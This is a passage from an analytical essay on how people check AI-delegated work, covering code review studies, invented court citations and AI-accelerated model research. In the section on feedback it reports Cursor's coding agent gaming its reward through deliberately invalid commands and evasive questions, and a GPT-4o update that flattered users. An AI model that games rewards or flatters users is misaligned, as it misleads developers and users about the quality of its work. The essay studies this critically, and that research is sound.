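Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings from the trial in segments of about ten seconds. On 44 tasks with AI, the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. The 9% isn't directly comparable to GDPval's 27% because it has a different denominator, the time spent working with AI. Testing and debugging had a separate label, though some of that was surely checking too. The developers were also getting help from AI rather than delegating to it. They received code in pieces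 and accepted fewer than 44% of those pieces, and three-quarters of the developers said they read every line.

The trial also didn't count the time colleagues spent reviewing the finished code, but it did count the time developers spent making fixes after those reviews. In Lijo's reanalysis, these fixes averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

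METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task took.

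Researchers can use logs to get around that problem. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January. A model estimated how long the successful work would have taken by hand, and METR compared this with the number of ten-minute windows in which the person typed something. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, which METR treats as a soft upper limit. The method can undercount time spent checking, because someone who types a request, reads the result for 40 minutes without typing and then replies is counted as having worked for 20.

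### The load on code reviewers

In most companies, a colleague reviews a change before it joins the shared code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that developers ordinarily spend 10% to 15% of their time on this, or four to six hours of a 40-hour week. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August, and the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week. The survey went only to people who had recently commented on code, which may explain part of the difference. But 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier.

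*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied company records of 196,212 code changes by 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output. Changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

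That 20% is elapsed time, which includes time a change spends waiting in a queue as well as time someone spends reviewing it. Public projects show the opposite pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes went through faster than people's in every month it covered, but more of them also went through with no review. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of how long checking takes, because it can fall when people skip the check.

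AI can also save an author time by shifting work to someone else. One developer in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) complained that colleagues produced code and documents faster with AI while others spent "disproportionately more time" correcting that work. A study that measures only the author's time would record this as a gain.

### The parts of a check

Checking includes understanding the work, finding errors, deciding whether they matter and repairing them. Automatic tests mostly help with finding errors and do little for a reviewer who can't tell what a change is for.

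Code seems to have become harder to understand now that AI writes some of it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said that authors now fail to explain or justify a change more often than before, and 26% said less often. A programmer who wrote the code by hand could usually answer a question about it, but one who passed on an agent's work may have to ask the agent. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) similarly argues that a research paper's author structures an argument once, but every later reader has to reconstruct it.

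Even in software, finding errors takes a lot of reading. Of the developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% compared agents' code with the requirements and 56% inspected the changed lines, while only 38% relied on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. But when 239 reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) ranked eight activities by the time they took, running the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes.

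How long to keep looking is partly a choice. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, so that finding one takes $\kappa$ minutes on average. If a draft contains an error with probability $q$, a repair takes $R$ minutes and a missed error costs $c$ minutes later, the total is lowest when the check lasts

$$V^* = \kappa \ln \frac{q\,(c - R)}{\kappa}$$

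minutes, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $c = 600$, a draft from a model that errs 20% of the time deserves a 16-minute check, and one from a model that errs 2% of the time deserves four. If missed errors cost ten times as much, the second draft deserves 16 minutes as well. The same piece of work can therefore have very different checking ratios at two firms that both behave sensibly. The exact formula depends on the assumed search curve and on there being at most one error, but the general lesson doesn't.

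Deciding whether an error matters takes much longer when experts disagree than when a test fails. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time about which deliverable was better. A director may notice in a minute that a memo on Brazil assumes a stable exchange rate, and the board may then spend an afternoon arguing about whether that makes the plan unworkable.

Studies differ on whether to count repair as part of checking time. METR's 9% includes cleaning up the code, while GDPval's 109 minutes cover only assessment, and GDPval treats any repair as a complete redo. METR's earlier review of agents' fixes estimated that repairing those that had passed their tests would take about a third as long as doing the work by hand, which suggests that assuming a complete redo is often too pessimistic.

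As tools catch more of the simple errors, the rest of checking makes up a larger share of the work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Better tests should shorten checking, but they can't bring the time close to zero for anyone who has to understand the code.

### What makes a check longer or shorter

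An agent that runs for longer usually produces more for the reviewer to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers also have to consider how the parts interact. Three changed components form three pairs, but ten form 45. A wrong assumption in the first hour can shape everything the agent does afterwards, and the reviewer sees only the result. But longer tasks also take longer by hand, so the ratio that matters for delegation, checking time to time by hand, rises only if checking time grows faster.

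Small changes take less time to read, and a preview lets the reviewer see what a change will do before accepting it. If the work comes with test results, the reviewer doesn't have to run the tests. But in a survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they encountered changes without evidence of adequate testing at least half the time.

People can use citations and stated confidence to decide what to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, calculated that reviewers have no basis for skipping any output when a tool provides neither. Requiring both cut the share of output that needed review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. The paper also found that evaluations done with hindsight understate the review burden by a factor of about 2.7, because real reviewers don't know in advance which answers are wrong.

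Making checks easier doesn't always reduce the time people spend on them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes five experiments from 2023 in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort. Some of the benefit may therefore be fewer missed errors rather than time saved.

### Minutes without errors, errors without minutes

Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write without AI. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. A study that recorded only time would rank the faster analyst higher.

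A study of consultants that Lijo reanalyses recorded both time and accuracy, on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Without AI, the consultants took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With AI and some training in prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes and made 0.245 more errors per task, so AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than $11.5/0.245 = 47$ minutes to correct. In another trial, physicians took about two minutes longer per case with AI and reasoned somewhat better. Neither result separates the time spent checking from the rest of the work.

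Other studies measured either review time or signs of missed errors, but not both. Patwardhan et al. timed the review but didn't count the errors that reviewers missed. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but they had no data on how long anyone spent reading, and counting reversals leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Comparisons between fields are even rarer. Testing the second premise would require using the same method to measure how long people take to check different kinds of work, such as bug fixes, contracts and clinical notes. GDPval applied one method to 44 occupations, but its analysis of savings uses a single average checking time of 109 minutes for all of them.

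## Work handed to AI and never checked

Studies of checking time cover only people who check. Many others accept AI work without looking at it closely, sometimes when a mistake could be serious. If enough people in a field do this, they could hand over hard-to-check work as readily as programmers hand over code, and the second premise would be wrong.

### A model of unchecked delegation

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In the simplest version these are

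$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t(i)}{S}$$

Here $i$ ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and $K$ combines computing power with reusable knowledge. $w$ is the wage, $t(i)$ is the time before the true quality of the work becomes clear, and $S$ is the experience of the people checking it. Developers can raise $K$ quickly by adding computing power, which makes every task cheaper to automate. Making verification cheaper requires faster feedback or checkers with more experience, and both come slowly.

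Automating a task saves money when $c_A$ is below the wage. Checking is affordable when $c_H$ is below $B$, the most the firm will spend on it. Together, the two conditions divide work into four regimes:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone (a bug fix with good tests) | Runaway Risk Zone (a strategy memo) |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone (repairing a leaking pipe) | Pure Tacit Zone (rescuing a failing company) |

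The paper defines a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. The gap can be negative even when some tasks are cheap to automate but not affordable to check (the Runaway Risk Zone). Suppose 60% of tasks are cheap to automate, 70% are affordable to check and 40% are both. The gap is −10 percentage points, yet 20% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat that zone as the real source of risk. They expect it to grow because $K$ grows faster than $S$.

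They don't expect firms to hold back, because a firm saves the wages immediately, while the losses may come years later and fall on someone else. In the model, the firm chooses $B$ to minimize

$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s(B))\,N$$

where $C(B)$ is its spending on checks, $N$ is the amount of AI work, $s(B)$ is the share it verifies and $\tau$ measures how closely the AI follows what people intended. The price the firm pays for each unit of harm is $\ell$. If $\ell$ is close to zero, checking brings the firm almost no benefit, so it spends as little as it can.

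The prediction therefore depends on who pays for the harm. A firm that had to pay for all of it would check more, or might not use AI for the task. The four regimes leave out that second option, because in all of them a firm uses AI whenever it costs less than a person.

In the model, people also get worse at checking. They gain experience by doing the work, so if AI halves their practice and nothing replaces it, their experience, $S$, eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. This assumes a fixed wage. In an extension where experts' pay rises faster than their experience, checks by more experienced people cost more, so less practice could raise or lower the cost of a check.

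All of this is theory, but researchers could test several of its predictions. It predicts that the unchecked share of AI work will rise as models improve, and that firms that bear the losses from their own failures will check more than similar firms that don't. It also predicts that people will check less when results take longer to appear, and that fields that hire fewer beginners will later become worse at finding errors. There is some evidence on the first two predictions.

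### Code that nobody reviewed

In a 2026 Sonar survey of over 1,100 professional developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking software, so it benefits if people think developers check too little. "Always" is also a strict standard, which a developer fails by not checking one throwaway script.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects. Of these, 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. People may have looked at more than the remaining 16%, since some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment.

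*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter in open-source AI research projects. In general, changes with more evidence of automation were less likely to get a formal review from a second person. For the 42 heaviest contributors, the review rate dropped below 30%. But if every contributor counts equally, the gap in review between AI-assisted and other changes disappears. A small number of prolific people therefore account for much of the missing review, and the volume of their work may matter more than their use of AI.

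The trend doesn't clearly support the model either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 34% of projects with agent-written changes accepted all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did by February 2026. Agents improved a lot over those months, so the model would predict a rise. However, the measure is crude, because reviewing even one change in fifty removes a project from the count.

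### Court filings with invented cases

Language models sometimes cite court cases that don't exist, and some people file documents containing those citations. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 12 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal data company.

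Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. These counts don't measure how often AI-assisted filings cause trouble, because nobody knows how many caused none. Some of the increase may also be due to judges looking harder.

A lawyer can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists, so the effort required can't explain why so many people skipped the check. The errors came to light because a judge or an opposing lawyer can easily do the same check. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. Those are much harder to notice, so the database probably misses most of them.

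### Experiments with wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In one experiment with 812 people, half could ask the AI for advice. Within each half, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

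| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence rating | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

People with access to the AI were right less often and much more confident than those without it. When offered money, they asked for advice in 4.9 cases out of six instead of 5.4, but they weren't noticeably more willing to say they didn't know. In a later experiment that reminded participants of the money before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. These experiments measure how people respond to bad advice but don't measure how often they get it.

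Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* found similar behaviour with reasoning puzzles. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate feedback raised people's rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it.

### Reasons to skip a check

Some people never consider checking, but others have reasons not to. In the terms of the earlier delegation inequality, a check of length $v$ finds an error with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$, and finding one replaces the loss $L$ with the time $W$ needed to redo the work. Once somebody has delegated a task, the check is worth doing if

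$$v < (1-p)(1-f)(L-W)$$

Low stakes make $L$ small. If the worst result of a mistake in a list of lunch options is having to make a new list, checking the list isn't worthwhile, and skipping the check harms nobody.

Past success raises the person's estimate of $p$. That may be why experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than new users. But someone who stops checking stops finding errors, so their trust can keep growing even if the work gets no better. Trust can also make a check worthless. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some who trusted the chatbot accepted its answers unchecked or asked the same chatbot to confirm them. Lawyers may trust products built for legal research, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%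 in such tools.

Deadlines make it harder to spare time for checking. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which a local lawyer said he had received a brief with invented citations at the last minute. But there is little evidence that deadlines matter much. When Shaw and Nave gave half the participants in one experiment only 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy generally fell, but people relied heavily on the AI with or without the limit.

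Sometimes $v$ is so large that a proper check costs more than the work is worth. Someone who can't afford a lawyer to write a brief probably can't afford one to check it. The second premise implies that people in this position will do the work themselves, but *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 users of a tool for reviewing research literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking. Users who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing to accept them unchecked.

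Finally, part of $L$ may fall on someone else. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT. The client, who was appealing a murder conviction, had more at stake than the lawyer, who risked a fine. With code, the extra work often falls on reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

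### When the person gains and others lose

Suppose a lawyer delegates a short court filing that takes an hour to write by hand. A 10-minute check catches four-fifths of bad filings. A missed error costs the lawyer two hours, but it costs everyone together 20 hours, including the time of the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge. The inequality then gives the longest check worth doing from each point of view:

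| Chance the AI is right | Longest check worthwhile for the lawyer | Longest check worthwhile for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 minutes | 4 hours 34 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 9 minutes |

The lawyer should do the 10-minute check when the AI is right 70% of the time. At 99%, skipping it is best overall. Between about 79% and 99%, skipping it is rational for the lawyer but harmful overall. At 95%, for example, skipping the check saves the lawyer about eight minutes on average, but other people lose 43 minutes.

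As in Huang and colleagues' model, a better AI can make the outcome worse for others. When the AI gets 70% of filings right, the lawyer checks its work, and 6% of filings reach the court with an error. That share rises to 10% when the AI gets 90% right, because the lawyer no longer checks.

### What is left of the second premise

This evidence shows that people sometimes rely on AI's work before they can tell whether it is right. It is less useful for comparing fields, because most of it measures whether people check the work, not how much work each field hands over. Software still accounts for the largest share of AI agents' actions, but easy checking is only one possible reason.

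The premise is more convincing if it refers to sound delegation, meaning delegation that does more good than harm when everyone's losses are counted. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Source citations, which make an answer easier to check, more consistently reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Easier checking therefore helps people reject bad work, whether or not it affects how much they delegate.

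This also changes the fourth premise. Companies might delegate a lot of strategy advice to AI early on, without knowing how good it is. Judgment-heavy work would then lag in reliability but not in use.

### Whether penalties bring checking back

One reply is that unchecked work can't last where mistakes are serious, because courts, insurers and embarrassing failures will make people check. Courts have started to respond. In June 2026 a US appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. According to UNC Law Library, a new state court rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Companies can be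 liable too. Blanchard and colleagues describe a tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot.

Typical penalties may be too small to make checking worthwhile. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the American lawyers' entries that recorded an amount above $1, which is ten hours' work for a lawyer who earns $300 an hour. In the example above, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, a fine of that size justifies the 10-minute check only if the court catches and fines at least 32% of bad filings. Suspension or a damaged reputation would lower that threshold.

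Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and courses for lawyers. In a Mississippi case in Charlotin's database, the judge disqualified a lawyer and ordered an audit of all past filings after finding five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI. Still, the rising count of bad filings doesn't prove that penalties fail, because the number of AI-assisted filings may have risen faster.

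Open-source software provides better evidence for the reply. Maintainers have to deal with the bad code they accept, so the people who decide whether to check bear more of the loss, and projects became much less likely to accept every agent's change unreviewed. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites research linking project policies on AI, which typically require disclosure and human involvement, with more extensive reviews. This fits the prediction that people check more when they bear the loss from failures, though maintainers who already cared about review may have been more likely to adopt such policies.

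Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete by guaranteeing the results of AI work and covering the losses when it fails, but this insurance is still mostly a forecast. To set a price, an insurer would need to know how often the work fails, which is hard to learn when the work is hard to check.

Liability has the same weakness, because someone has to trace the loss to the unchecked work. A judge can do that for an invented case by looking it up. Nobody may ever be able to do it for the memo about Brazil, and then nobody will be held liable for skipping the check.

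## How delegated work feeds back into better models

The third premise, that capability and delegation strengthen each other, requires delegated work to improve later models. This could happen in two ways. In the data loop, developers train models on the results of delegated work, such as records of how an agent fixed a bug and whether the programmer kept the fix. In the research loop, AI companies delegate their own coding, do research faster and so build better models sooner.

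Either loop could add to progress without making it accelerate. Suppose an improvement of size 1 attracts enough extra work to produce another of size $k$, which leads to one of size $k^2$, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.3$, the loop adds 43% to each improvement, which is useful but limited. Each round of improvement produces another at least as large only if $k$ is at least 1.

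### The data loop, step by step

1. The agent does a task for a user, such as editing three files to fix a bug.
2. The outcome leaves a signal. For example, the user accepts the edit, or the program fails to build.
3. The developer discards signals it can't interpret or has no right to use, and turns the rest into rewards.
4. The training procedure updates the model. The developer tests the new version and releases it to users, whose work provides the next signals.

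The signals differ in how soon they arrive and what they miss:

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts an edit | Seconds | Faults the user didn't notice |
| The program builds and passes its tests | Minutes | Anything the tests don't cover |
| A colleague merges the change | Hours or days | Faults the reviewer didn't notice |
| Nobody reverses the change later | Weeks or months | Faults nobody has found yet |

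Even an acceptance or a rejection can be hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment in which a code suggestion tool recorded a rejection if the programmer didn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the programmer had stopped to answer the phone and never read the suggestion. Accidents like this mostly average out because they affect good and bad suggestions alike, but a general tendency to accept plausible, incorrect code would not.

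### Cursor's online training

The coding company Cursor has described how it runs this loop for two models. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

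$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore earns the most by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The training method needs examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. One round took one and a half to two hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other developers released a new model only every few months.

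The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. These figures show that the model learned when to withhold a suggestion, but not that it learned to write better code.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles larger requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that each training round used billions of tokens from real use and took about five hours. Cursor had mainly trained Composer in simulated coding environments, but programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers, and real use shows how they respond to the agent's work.

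Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These results support the third premise, since delegated work improved the model. But the gains are modest, and we can't tell from a single comparison whether later rounds helped more or less than earlier ones.

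We should also expect diminishing returns because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes, so doubling the number of users reduces it by only 29%. New users may still be valuable if they bring unfamiliar tasks, but more of the same work probably adds little for a product as busy as Tab.

### Feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour

Cursor's agent, Composer, learned ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent sent a tool an invalid command, so the agent learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

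An agent that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users limit this kind of cheating because they have work to do and complain when the agent doesn't help. But users can only complain about failures they notice, and they may like some of the work whose failures they miss.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

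The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its usual measures of success were based partly on the same kind of approval it was training the model to win.

Flattery can do less damage to the data loop in software, because a programmer who accepts a broken fix may find out when the program crashes, and can then reject it. A director who likes a flattering memo about Brazil may never learn that the advice was bad. The argument is therefore right that the data loop favours work that is easy to check.

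### Why most experience never reaches training

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies waste most of what their models could learn from use. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve them. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting classroom exercises but may never take an internship.

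Some of the waste is deliberate, because customers don't want their confidential work to end up in a model that their competitors also use. In 2025, OpenAI's terms kept business customers' data out of training by default, and Anthropic's commercial terms ruled out training on customers' content. A model developer may also never see the outcome of the work. Cursor can check whether an edit survives because the programmer works in its editor, but a model developer that only receives requests from another company's software may not know whether anyone used the answer.

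Many fields also produce too few signals to detect small improvements. By the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 39,000 outcomes from each version of the model to detect a rise in the acceptance rate from 50% to 51%. Tab receives enough requests for both versions in under 20 seconds, though not every request leads to a suggestion. A consulting firm that wrote 100 market-entry memos a year would need nearly 800 years to produce that many.

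Longer tasks make feedback rarer even in software. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user looks at the result. They also expect each piece of feedback to be more informative, because the user will judge a complete outcome.

Conflicting preferences among users cause another problem. If half of a company's programmers want a comment above every function and the other half delete such comments, the rewards cancel out and the shared model learns neither preference. Cursor is exploring versions of its model for particular organizations. Patel points out that online learning has so far needed the same objective across millions of users, because one user's sessions contain too little data to retrain a model.

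Patel describes a possible solution called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model with the whole session in its context has information about the job that the original model lacks. Training adjusts the original model to match the predictions of the copy that has this context, so that it retains the information after the session ends. This provides a training signal at every token and needs no automatic checker. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an agent for a week and then give a thumbs-up, after which the model would be trained to retain information from that week's work. That would help with sparse data, but the thumbs-up could still reward a mistake that pleased the user.

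### Delegated coding and the pace of AI research

The research loop avoids most of these obstacles because an AI company can delegate its own coding without its customers' data. The loop can also help fields that produce no useful feedback. If agents help researchers find a more efficient way to train models, the next model may be better at strategy advice as well as code.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

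The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
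| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could instead see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace.

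METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

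Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The published numbers don't fully support the judgment on their own, so readers have to take it partly on trust.

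The assessment also covers more than delegation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Some of the acceleration could have come from researchers using AI for help, so not all of it can count as evidence for the third premise.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

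Suppose that better methods and growth in computing power each contributed half of earlier progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because $0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. In a simple model where labour $L$ and experimental computing power $K$ matter equally, research output is

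$$Q = \sqrt{L \times K}$$

To triple $Q$ without increasing $K$, the company needs nine times as much labour. Cotra first estimates the required increase at four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The figure depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the company would need only about five times as much labour.

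Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls. METR gave those polls little weight because the respondents had not thought much about their answers, and its 2025 trial had found that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

The same model shows how the loop could weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three links: better models do more research work, that work increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The assessment made Davidson much more confident in the first link. The second is less certain, because a shortage of experiments may leave extra researchers, human or artificial, waiting. A doubling of progress rules out the view that this shortage prevents any large acceleration, but it could still limit progress later.

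*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. For the research loop, $k$ could therefore plausibly be at or above 1, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to establish that.

### Google's report of steady progress

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind, finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to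 more computing power and organizational investment.

Delegating a lot of coding was therefore not enough to visibly speed up progress at Google DeepMind, perhaps because writing code was not what limited its research.

On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both this and the October report could be true. If discoveries keep getting harder, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. The situation may also have changed in a month, and an executive has commercial reasons to describe progress favourably.

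The two companies may differ. METR's lower estimate for all developers suggests that Anthropic's acceleration was unusual, although METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was.

Neither company's results show whether the research loop helps with work that relies heavily on judgment. METR based its estimate on tasks with clear answers and cautions that progress on less well-defined work may differ.

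### Two fields with different checking times

A toy model with illustrative numbers shows how learning speed and checking time combine. In both fields, a task takes $W = 60$ minutes by hand and $a = 5$ minutes to explain to an agent, and the agent initially fails 40% of the time. Checks catch every error, and a person redoes failed tasks by hand.

In field A, failures halve every four months and a check takes $v = 5$ minutes. In field B, they halve every eight months and a check takes 45. Under the earlier delegation inequality, $v < pW - a$, delegation saves time once the failure rate falls below

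$$1 - \frac{a+v}{W}$$

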